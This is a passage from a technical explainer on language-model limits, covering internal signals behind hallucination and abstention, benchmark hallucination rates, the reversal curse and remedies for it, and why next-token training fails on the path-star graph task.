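*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the proposed remedy. It argues that a transformer has no mechanism for detecting when it lacks grounds for an answer, so a model that learned to abstain would only reproduce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples, regardless of how benchmarks scored it. Researchers can test part of this claim by examining models' internals.

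### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computation from feature to feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found that the model declines to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this refusal, which lets the model answer.

This mechanism works well when the name and the requested fact are both familiar or both unfamiliar. It fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. For example, a scientist's name might appear thousands of times in the training data without a birthday. The name then suppresses the refusal, and the model produces a plausible date. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also describes Claude's refusal as sometimes being overridden incorrectly.

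Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already tested a similar mechanism in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Using sparse autoencoders, they found directions in the model's internal vectors that indicate whether it recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. They then altered the vectors along these directions while the model processed a question. Some of these changes made the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, and others made it invent attributes for unknown entities that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

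The researchers trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining had apparently produced a familiarity signal, which fine-tuning then connected to refusal. The researchers also found that the directions disrupt later attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last position.

These results count against the claim that transformers have no internal signal to guide abstention. But the signal reflects familiarity with an entity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about it. That may be one reason discrimination is poor. The evidence is also narrow. It comes from two small models, and Ferrando and colleagues tested their interventions only in English, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

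### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has run a test that penalises wrong answers since November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm calculates a hallucination rate as

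wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that answers many questions correctly can therefore still have a high rate.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, shows a rate of 4 percent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79 percent correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, which implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right.

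These differences suggest that guessing is not inevitable in a finished model. The Gemini models must also lack many facts, but they rarely guess at them. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate, either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8 percent, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. But a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

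Models can guess less often without giving fewer correct answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing at maximum effort had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

Scoring has also moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10 percent of the firm's main index. Another 5 percent is the share of questions the model fails to answer correctly on which it doesn't hallucinate. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest gains from an extra guess only if the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be correct.

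## Why does a model that learns "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"?

A model can also fail to produce a fact that its training data did contain. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) named this kind of failure. When a model's training text states a fact only as "A is B", a model prompted with B is no more likely to produce A than a random alternative.

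Reversing a statement often requires different words, as when "Alice's husband is Bob" becomes "Bob's wife is Alice". The term "reversal curse" covers only reversals that follow from the original statement, so a model that doesn't infer "Bob likes Alice" from "Alice likes Bob" is making no error.

### Invented people and celebrities' parents

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen before, so they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They divided the facts into groups of 30. In one group every training sentence gave the name first, and in another every sentence gave the description first. A further group gave both orders in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such sentences are reversible. With 30 paraphrases of each fact, a group had 900 documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3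 on this material and asked about the one-order facts in new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

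A model could answer wrongly even if it had partly learned the reversed fact, so the researchers also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference at any model size. Changing the training settings, switching to Llama-1 and using a dataset more than ten times as large didn't help either.

To test real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, and its correct answers gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers then asked for the child of each parent in these pairs, GPT-4 succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

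This second experiment is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but that can't explain the whole gap, because Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Facts in the prompt

Models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the sentences and gave another the whole training set in its prompt. Each test question gave a description, and the researchers checked which of four names the model assigned the highest probability.

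When the sentences were in the prompt, the model selected the right name almost every time. The fine-tuned copy was almost never right, scoring below the 25 percent expected from random choice. It always favored names that had been prediction targets during training, regardless of the description. This resembles the effect of the prior in the cipher experiments. Fine-tuning had made certain names more likely as outputs, and the model had learned nothing from the description that could correct this.

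Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. A model fine-tuned on these articles reversed relations more often than chance. The researchers suggest that the model could also infer a reversed relation from other statements. For example, someone who has read only "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can guess from the wings that eagles are a type of bird. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning on them.

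So the models can apply the rule of reversal. The difficulty lies in what training on a sentence does to the weights.

### One weight for each ordered pair

Imagine a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, using a table of weights. The entry W_xy is the logit of token y when the current token is x, so the row for x holds all the predictions that can follow x. The loss on the text "A B", leaving out the prediction of A itself, is

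L = − log p(B | A) = − W_AB + log Σᵥ exp(W_Av)

Every weight in this formula is in A's row. The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂W_AB = p(B | A) − 1

∂L/∂W_Av = p(v | A) for every other token v

and it is zero for all the other rows. A training step raises W_AB, lowers the rest of A's row, and leaves B's row as it was.

With four tokens, all weights at zero and a learning rate of 1, one training step on "A B" changes W_AB to 0.75 and the other three weights in A's row to −0.25. The probability of B after A rises from 0.25 to 0.48. The probability of A after B stays at 0.25, however often the model trains on "A B". Training on other pairs in both orders, such as "C D" and "D C", doesn't help, because it changes only the rows of C and D. The table has no place to store a general rule that sentences can be reversed.

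Real networks don't have a separate weight for every pair. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, first studied a model in which every token has a fixed random vector and the logit of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a learned matrix. A training step on "x y" adds η x(y − ȳ)ᵀ to Θ. Here η is the learning rate and ȳ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The two logits then change as follows:

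y after x: η (x·x)((y − ȳ)·y)

x after y: η (y·x)((y − ȳ)·x)

The vectors have length about 1, so x·x is about 1. But random vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with dot products of roughly 1/√d in size. At d = 1,024 this is about 0.03, so the step hardly changes the reverse logit.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the problem persists through training, even if the model sees every other pair in both orders. For any small ε, if d is large enough, then with high probability

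reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

With ε = 0.01, for example, training that cuts the loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at 93 percent or more of its starting value. For a one-layer transformer on three-token sentences, they prove that the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, the chance of picking it at random from the M tokens in the vocabulary.

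The transformer proof starts from zero weights, and in sentences this short, attention has only one token to attend to. The researchers also trained a deeper, 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 reversals. The logits from B to A had stayed near zero for exactly those 60 pairs.

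### One distribution, many orders

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the failure as a special case of a wider one. By the chain rule, the probability of a two-part text has two equal forms:

p(A, B) = p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B)

In a true probability distribution, p(A) p(B | A) equals p(B) p(A | B), but a network's estimates need not agree. Left-to-right training fits p(A) and p(B | A) but does not directly train p(A | B). The probability of a text of D tokens can be factored in D! (D factorial) orders. A model has the factorization curse if the probability it assigns to a text in its training order differs from the probability it assigns in some other order. Similarly, a model that has memorised a list of football players, each followed by a position and a nationality, may invent players when asked for those who fit a description.

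In principle, the reverse answer can be computed from the model's forward estimates. By Bayes' rule, p(A | B) is proportional to p(B | A) p(A), so a program could ask the model for every celebrity's mother and pick the celebrity for whom "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" was most probable. A single pass that starts from her name does not perform this search.

### Reversing the text

The simplest remedy is to add training text in which B comes before A. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, with the usual next-token loss.

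Training on reversed text works best when each name keeps its internal word order. In a test with artificial names, reversing the text word by word gave 95.8 percent accuracy on reverse questions for two-word names, but 16.9 percent for three-word names and 2.0 percent for five-word names. This reversal teaches a model to produce "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but the answer has to begin with "Mary". Keeping each name intact and reversing everything around it gave 100 percent accuracy at all three lengths. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order worked equally well if the chunks could be as long as the names.

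With random chunks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's accuracy at reversing invented facts it had learned name first rose from 0 to 99 percent. The gain was much smaller when the researchers used the method in pretraining. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions, keeping names intact in 5 percent of the reversed text. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, it named the celebrity 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for a model trained on two trillion ordinary tokens. The version with random chunks reached 6.6 percent. It averaged 48.8 on standard benchmarks, only slightly below the ordinary model's 49.4, despite having seen half as much distinct text.

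A language model can also write the reversed sentences. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training documents, prompted it to write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. For the invented celebrities, fine-tuning on the expanded data worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt.

### Hiding words and filling them in

Masked training replaces some tokens with a mask symbol and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. If the mask covers A in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B.

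The BERT family of models uses a fixed rate, typically masking 15 percent of the tokens. Kitouni and colleagues point out that this seldom hides the whole of a long name, so part of the answer usually remains visible. They drew a new rate between 0 and 100 percent for each example instead. On a task of matching artificial keys and values, the results were:

| Training | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
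|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, plus text reversed token by token | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at a varying rate | 100% | 100% |

The gain was smaller on questions about Wikipedia articles. In models with 100 million parameters, switching from next-token training to a varying rate raised reverse accuracy from 4.3 to 7.9 percent but lowered forward accuracy from 14 to 11 percent. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next token, and in these experiments the reverse direction took much longer to learn than the forward one.

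In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied GLM, a language model that supports both next-token prediction and filling in blanks. They fine-tuned it with each objective on facts about invented people. On reverse questions, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 0 percent with next-token prediction and 88 percent with blank filling. The 10-billion-parameter version scored 0 and 74 percent. Blank filling also lets the model attend to words on both sides of the gap, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the causal mask.

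### A bridge from Alice to Alice

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to solve the problem without training on reversed facts. They added sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In the table of separate weights, these sentences would do harm, because training B to predict B lowers every other weight in B's row, including the one for A. But a transformer computes these weights as a product of two matrices, the value and output matrices of its attention heads, and this changes which solution gradient descent reaches.

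Among all the products that fit the training data, gradient descent in their model tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A simplified case with one couple shows why this matters. Put the inputs Alice and Bob in the columns and the outputs Alice and Bob in the rows, and let x be the unknown weight from Bob to Alice:

| | Input Alice | Input Bob |
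|---|---|---|
| Output Alice | 0 | x |
| Output Bob | 1 | 0 |

The 1 is the trained fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and x is the entry for the reverse fact. The nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. If the bridge sentences turn both zeros into ones, the norm becomes √(4 + (x − 1)²) for x up to 1 and rises again above 1. It is now smallest when x = 1, so the simplest matrix that fits the data includes the reverse fact.

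Ma and colleagues prove this for a one-layer transformer with any number of couples. When the model trains on forward facts alone, the weights that should map each Bob to the right Alice give every candidate the same logit. Adding the bridge gives the right candidate the highest logit. The proof fixes the attention weights and assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the inverse relation is built into the model from the start.

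The researchers fine-tuned a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 100 invented couples. With the plain bridge sentence, "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned the reversals. Its accuracy on them reached about 50 percent when they rewrote the bridge as a question, "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice", and repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when each name was a one-token number but only 10 percent when names were three tokens long. The model also learned a shortcut of copying the name after "wife of", so it sometimes answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

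Ma and colleagues describe their method as working without reversed training data, which is true in the sense that no training question gives Bob and asks for Alice. But the version that worked trains the model to answer "Alice" after "The wife of", which partly trains it for the reverse question.

### Two entries for one fact

A model repaired to answer in both directions might have learned one fact that it can use in either direction, or two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigates which of these happens.

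They compared ordinary next-token training with two repairs. One was BERT-style masked training. The other kept a decoder and its causal mask but put a masked copy of each training sentence before the complete one, as in "[MASK] > B [SEP] A > B". The loss covered only the part after the separator. To predict A there, the model had to use the B in the masked copy. At test time, the model got the plain prompt "B <".

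Most facts appeared in both directions in training, and the test used facts that had appeared only forwards. The simplest dataset had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which makes 40,000 sentences. The researchers held out the reverse of 200 facts and trained models from scratch on the rest. For the nonsense words and the invented celebrities, they fine-tuned BERT-Large and Google's Gemma 3 4B. Next-token training scored close to 0 percent throughout. In the last column below, the researchers repeated both repairs but never masked A, the source entity:

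| Dataset | Masked training | Decoder with masked copies | Either method, A never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their objective, so the first two columns don't show which repair is better.)

The zeros are the most informative result because these models still practised filling in blanks, and the masked model could still look at words on both sides. They lacked only practice at predicting A from B. When the researchers varied which parts of the simple dataset they masked, the decoder had some success in every setup where they sometimes masked A. The masked model succeeded reliably only when they masked both A and B, so predicting A was necessary for both methods but not always enough.

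When the masked copy leaves A visible, A still follows the separator in the decoder, so the model predicts A but can simply copy it. Ma and colleagues' bridge question also contains the name the model has to produce, yet it led to a score of about 50 percent on reversals. Evidently a model doesn't always need practice in going from B to A. Coda-Forno and colleagues show that their two repairs depend on that practice, but this doesn't rule out methods that work without it.

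The researchers then recorded the hidden values of the repaired models' MLP blocks at the point where the model answers, for 20 facts and their reverses. If a model stored each fact once and used it in both directions, the vectors for a fact and its reverse should be closer to each other than to those of other facts. Instead, they were far apart.

A fixed transformation could still connect two distant vectors, just as the difference between "man" and "woman" in some models resembles the difference between "king" and "queen". To test this, the researchers subtracted each reversed fact's vector from the forward fact's vector, then trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from differences between separate facts. For the decoder, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of different facts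 about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

I would be an overstatement to call this settled.

The probe could detect only linear structure, and the two vectors have to produce different names, so some distance between them is expected even if the model stores the fact once somewhere else. The two measurements also rank the models differently by how strongly they group facts by entity. But the result is consistent with the toy model, in which the weight from A to B is separate from the weight from B to A, and a repair works by also training the second.

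### A failure to bind?

People who learn that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone seem to attach the fact to a single concept of Mary Stone, whether they are asked who Tom's wife is or who Mary's husband is. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that transformers lack this ability. Cognitive scientists call the question of how a brain or a network combines scattered information into a single concept the "binding problem".

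Wang and Sun first removed names from the task by giving each person and relation its own learned vector. They trained ordinary decoders to predict the second person in each fact. The models saw thousands of facts in both directions, then had to reverse facts they had seen in only one. They succeeded, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 means always first and 0.5 could mean always second.) The researchers trained for 3 million steps and reported the best score that any checkpoint reached on the test facts, which slightly inflates the scores. Even so, the experiment shows that next-token training doesn't always prevent a transformer from learning reversal.

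This is hard to reconcile with the failure of Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model, which also had one token per entity. Its training data included only 140 pairs in both orders, while Wang and Sun's smallest training set had 2,500 entities and six pairs of relations. The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token model failed after training on almost 40,000 sentences. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition matters.

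When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0 percent, whatever the depth of the network. They propose two causes. The first is inconsistency. A transformer builds a vector for "Mary Stone" in its lower layers when it reads her name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write it, and nothing makes the two match. The second is entanglement, meaning that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. If a and b are the vectors for two people, and α and β are the MLP activations that produce them, a training step changes a by

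Δa = − η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the intended correction. The second is a correction meant for b, and it grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping activations.

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal vector instead of a token. Their model must predict the vector its lower layers produce when they read Mary Stone's name. It had substantial success on reversals without reversed text or masking. Performance fell as the network got deeper and as more people shared a first or last name, which fits the entanglement account. Replacing an MLP layer with a memory layer, which uses only a few of its many units for each name, greatly improved the results. The memory layer didn't help an ordinary transformer, so consistency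 seems to be the more basic requirement.

The design relies on the researchers' knowledge of the task. They had to specify where each concept appeared in the text, and they built the memory layer on the assumption that every name belongs to exactly one concept, which would cause trouble with synonyms. The experiments support the binding hypothesis in this small set of names and relations, but they don't show that the same two causes operate in a large model trained on ordinary text.

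### Objective or architecture?

Reverse training is the clearest evidence that the reversal curse is not a limit of the architecture. Golovneva and colleagues kept the transformer, the causal mask and the next-token loss, changed only the training text, and got nearly perfect reversals of invented facts. Suitable weights therefore exist, so the curse is a problem of learnability rather than expressivity. The decoder with masked copies also shows that a causal mask does not prevent reversal. Successful repairs of this kind all give the model practice in predicting A from B.

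But architecture influences how far that practice carries over. Masked training on "A is B" teaches a model to fill the gap in "[MASK] is B", while the reverse question, "B is [MASK]", puts the gap on the other side of B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions step by step. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, they argue that the training objective alone doesn't explain why these models can still fill the gap in the reverse question.

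In a one-layer version, B contributes α·Y_AB to the logit of A, where α is the attention from the masked position to B and Y_AB measures how strongly B supports A. If the network encodes position only in the attention scores, as rotary embeddings do, Y_AB is the same whether B comes before or after the masked position. Training on one order can therefore strengthen B's support for A in the other. If the network instead adds a position vector to each token, B's contribution depends on its position.

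Jeon and colleagues tested this with ten-token sequences in which the token to predict always came before its partner. All the models learned this order almost perfectly. On the reverse order, the model with added position vectors scored 11.5 percent, the one with rotary embeddings scored 43.1 percent, and the one with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance, scored 99.8 percent. A one-layer next-token model scored 0 percent. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the right reverse answer rose during training on forward sentences, though it stayed below that of the forward answer.

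This sharing is consistent with the finding of two entries. Y_AB is used in both arrangements where B is given and A is missing. A different weight, Y_BA, stores the knowledge that leads from A to B, and masked training strengthens that weight when B is hidden.

The training objective and the order of the text best explain why a model lacks a particular reverse fact. They explain less well why thousands of examples in both orders don't teach it to reverse a new one. The details of the architecture seem to matter more there, including how the network represents names and positions and how it factorises its weights.

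### Newer models

The best-known direct tests of a deployed model are now old. The celebrity questions date from 2023, and in March 2024 Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" in the American national anthem. GPT-4 gave the wrong line, although it could continue the song correctly when given the right one. More recent experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 show that fine-tuning still produces the reversal curse in newer models, but they used invented facts and mostly small networks, so they don't measure how often a frontier model of late 2026 fails on real facts.

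Wang and Sun tested o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on long arithmetic problems with all the facts in the prompt, where models can reverse them. A useful test would need real facts that occur in only one order in the training data, and outsiders can rarely check whether a fact meets that condition. Well-known facts usually occur in both orders, so the failure should be most common for obscure ones.

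The test would also have to separate recall from reasoning and search. A model that can look up Mary Lee Pfeiffer has the answer in its prompt. One that reasons before answering could list actors of about the right age and recall each one's mother, using the son-to-mother direction it has learned. Either method would give the right answer without any change to the weights that lead from her name to her son's.

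## Why does next-token training fail to teach some tasks that the network can perform?

A common argument against next-token prediction is that small errors compound. Suppose a task has a single correct answer of L tokens, and a model gets each token wrong with probability ε when all the earlier ones are right. Its chance of writing the whole answer is then about

(1 − ε)^L

At an error rate of 1 percent per token, the chance of 200 correct tokens in a row is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. An error rate of 0.1 percent would raise it to 82 percent.

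Against the argument that errors compound during generation, defenders of next-token prediction can cite the chain rule of probability, which guarantees that some next-token predictor reproduces any given distribution of texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that neither argument is about training. The chain rule shows only that a good predictor exists, while the compounding argument presupposes that training has already found one. A program could in principle repair errors made during generation by checking each step and backing up after a mistake, but the failure in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle happens earlier, during training.

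### A path with one hard step

The puzzle, called the path-star task, uses a graph in which several arms lead away from a central node. A small example comes from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*:

4 → 9 → 1 → 3

4 → 8 → 2 → 7

4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model doesn't see the arms laid out like this. It receives the connections in random order:

2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6, 1→3, 8→2, 4→9, 5→10

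It also receives the start, 4, and the goal, 7, and has to write the path "4 8 2 7". Each puzzle has its own random node numbers, so memorising routes doesn't help. The easy method is to work backwards. The only connection into 7 comes from 2, and the only connection into 2 comes from 8, which is next to the start.

During training, however, teacher forcing reveals the true path one node at a time:

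| Revealed so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 4 8 | 2 | Find the connection that starts at 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Find the connection that starts at 2 |

The last two predictions take one lookup each, which attention heads learn easily. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works on every puzzle, so even unlimited data wouldn't discourage it, whereas more data can expose shortcuts that depend on accidental patterns in a dataset.

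Once the model has learned the cheat, almost all the remaining loss comes from the first choice, where guessing among three arms gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The model has to learn the whole backward trace from that one token. Getting part of the trace right doesn't help, because a single wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. If the network could perform any of |C| operations at each of l steps, it would have to search |C|^l combinations for the one that lowers the loss. With 10 operations and 5 steps, that is 100,000.

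This argument is informal and has known exceptions. For example, the search is much shorter if the network tends to repeat the same operation at every step. But the argument explains why it matters that the later nodes no longer contribute to the loss. If they did, the model could learn the trace one lookup at a time, first 2 from 7 and then 8 from 2.

### Accuracy at chance

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention. Each model trained on 200,000 puzzles, and the test puzzles had the same shape as the training ones. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with the start included in the number of nodes:

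| Puzzle | Chance | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes each | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes each | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes each | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes each | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model fit its training puzzles but solved new ones no more often than if it had picked an arm at random. The other two models also scored at about chance on these puzzles. To check for the cheat, the researchers started each model on a randomly chosen arm. GPT-2 Large followed that arm to the end more than 99 percent of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

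Teacherless training removes the cheat by replacing the revealed nodes with copies of a meaningless symbol, so the model has to predict the entire path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the puzzle types. On the one whose progress the researchers plotted, it learned the later nodes first, as the backward solution would suggest. This shows that the network can work out the first node without writing any steps. But the method failed completely on arms of 20 nodes, the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest puzzle, and Mamba never succeeded. Without an easy lookup to start from, the models usually couldn't even fit the training data.

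Reversing the answer, so that the model writes "7 2 8 4", makes every step a simple lookup. All three models learned this version in nearly every setting.

The cheat does harm because it stops the other tokens from helping the model learn the first node. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which removed any interference from later nodes, accuracy was still at chance. Compounding errors contributed almost nothing to the failure, since the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any mistakes when given the correct first node.

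A program could solve this particular puzzle by trying every arm until one ended at the goal. But the program would then be doing the search instead of the network, and the number of attempts would multiply in a task with many such choices.

### How general is the failure?

Frydenlund reproduced the failure and then looked for what makes the task hard. A decoder with ordinary training solved the task in all 11 runs at every size tested when the question came before the graph and only the arms were shuffled, with the connections within each arm left in order. It never solved the task when every connection was shuffled separately.

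The causal mask causes part of the difficulty because it lets information move only forward through the list. A decoder therefore needs one rule for joining 8→2 to 2→7 when 8→2 comes first, and another when it comes second. Frydenlund still wrote a solution to the shuffled version in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. This proved that a decoder can solve the task, so the failure lies in learning the solution.

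Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several small changes that let decoders learn the shuffled version too. One changes only the training questions, which name a random node on the arm instead of always naming the node at its end. In the example above, a question that names 8 reveals the first step, one that names 2 requires one step back, and one that names 7 requires two. The model can learn these in order, although the cheat is available in all of them. So training doesn't have to prevent the cheat, as long as it includes easier versions of the hard step.

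Hiding some of the revealed nodes also worked, as did training on arms of different lengths, or training on branching trees and testing on plain stars. These results fit the same explanation. All of these methods did worse as the graphs grew, and none worked reliably beyond small graphs. The random-node question was also sensitive to the setup, and succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with the fixed dataset and other settings of the original experiment.

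Frydenlund also questions whether the task is about planning. In one experiment, models first had to write out which starting node went with which end node. They learned this task in only 4 of 80 runs. They identified both sets of nodes and put them in order, but usually couldn't match them up. Matching them requires following an arm, but not choosing which arm to take. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is rebuilding the arms from a shuffled list.

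This weakens a broader conjecture that Bachmann and Nagarajan made but didn't test. They suggested that a model trained on novels might learn to write plot twists without planning them, because the earlier pages it sees in training make each resolution easy to predict. The narrower finding has held up well, since ordinary training failed in Frydenlund's experiments even on nine-node graphs with a constant supply of new puzzles.

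*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) narrows the claim further. In its experiments, the model memorised one large star-shaped graph in its weights instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. It trained on single connections and on complete paths to some of the end nodes, then had to find paths to the remaining end nodes. Next-token training succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100 percent on some of them. It succeeded even when the loss on the path examples covered only the first node, which should be nearly hopeless according to the search argument.

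The explanation seems to lie in the embeddings. Nodes on the same arm ended up with similar vectors, so the model could replace the chain of lookups with one comparison, choosing the neighbour of the centre that best matched the goal. When the researchers froze the embeddings, the models failed. For the largest graphs, the training data also had to give each connection in both directions, to avoid the reversal curse. Researchers still only partly understand why training arranges the embeddings this way, but the result shows that the difficulty of a multi-step task depends on the representation the model learns as well as the number of steps.

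### Predicting further ahead

If predicting only the next token lets a model avoid looking ahead, one remedy is to train it to predict more. Multi-token prediction adds losses for several later tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to predict its own next internal vector.

Let hₜ be the vector at position t after the last layer. During training, a small extra network receives hₜ and the next token, and tries to predict hₜ₊₁. The full loss is

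L = L_token + λ₁ L_vector + λ₂ L_prob

L_token is the usual next-token loss. L_vector measures how far the predicted vector is from the real one, and L_prob measures how much the token probabilities produced by the two vectors differ. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the added terms. The transformer can generate text without the extra network, so ordinary generation is unchanged.

In the small star, the extra network receives the vector at 4 and the token 8, and has to predict the vector at 8, from which the model will predict 2. The extra network has no access to the list of connections, so the vector at 4 must already contain the information that 2 comes after 8. Applying the network repeatedly extends this requirement to the rest of the arm. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both tokens and vectors perfectly, each vector contains everything in the earlier text that is relevant to later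 tokens. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because attention can retrieve information from the earlier text at each step.

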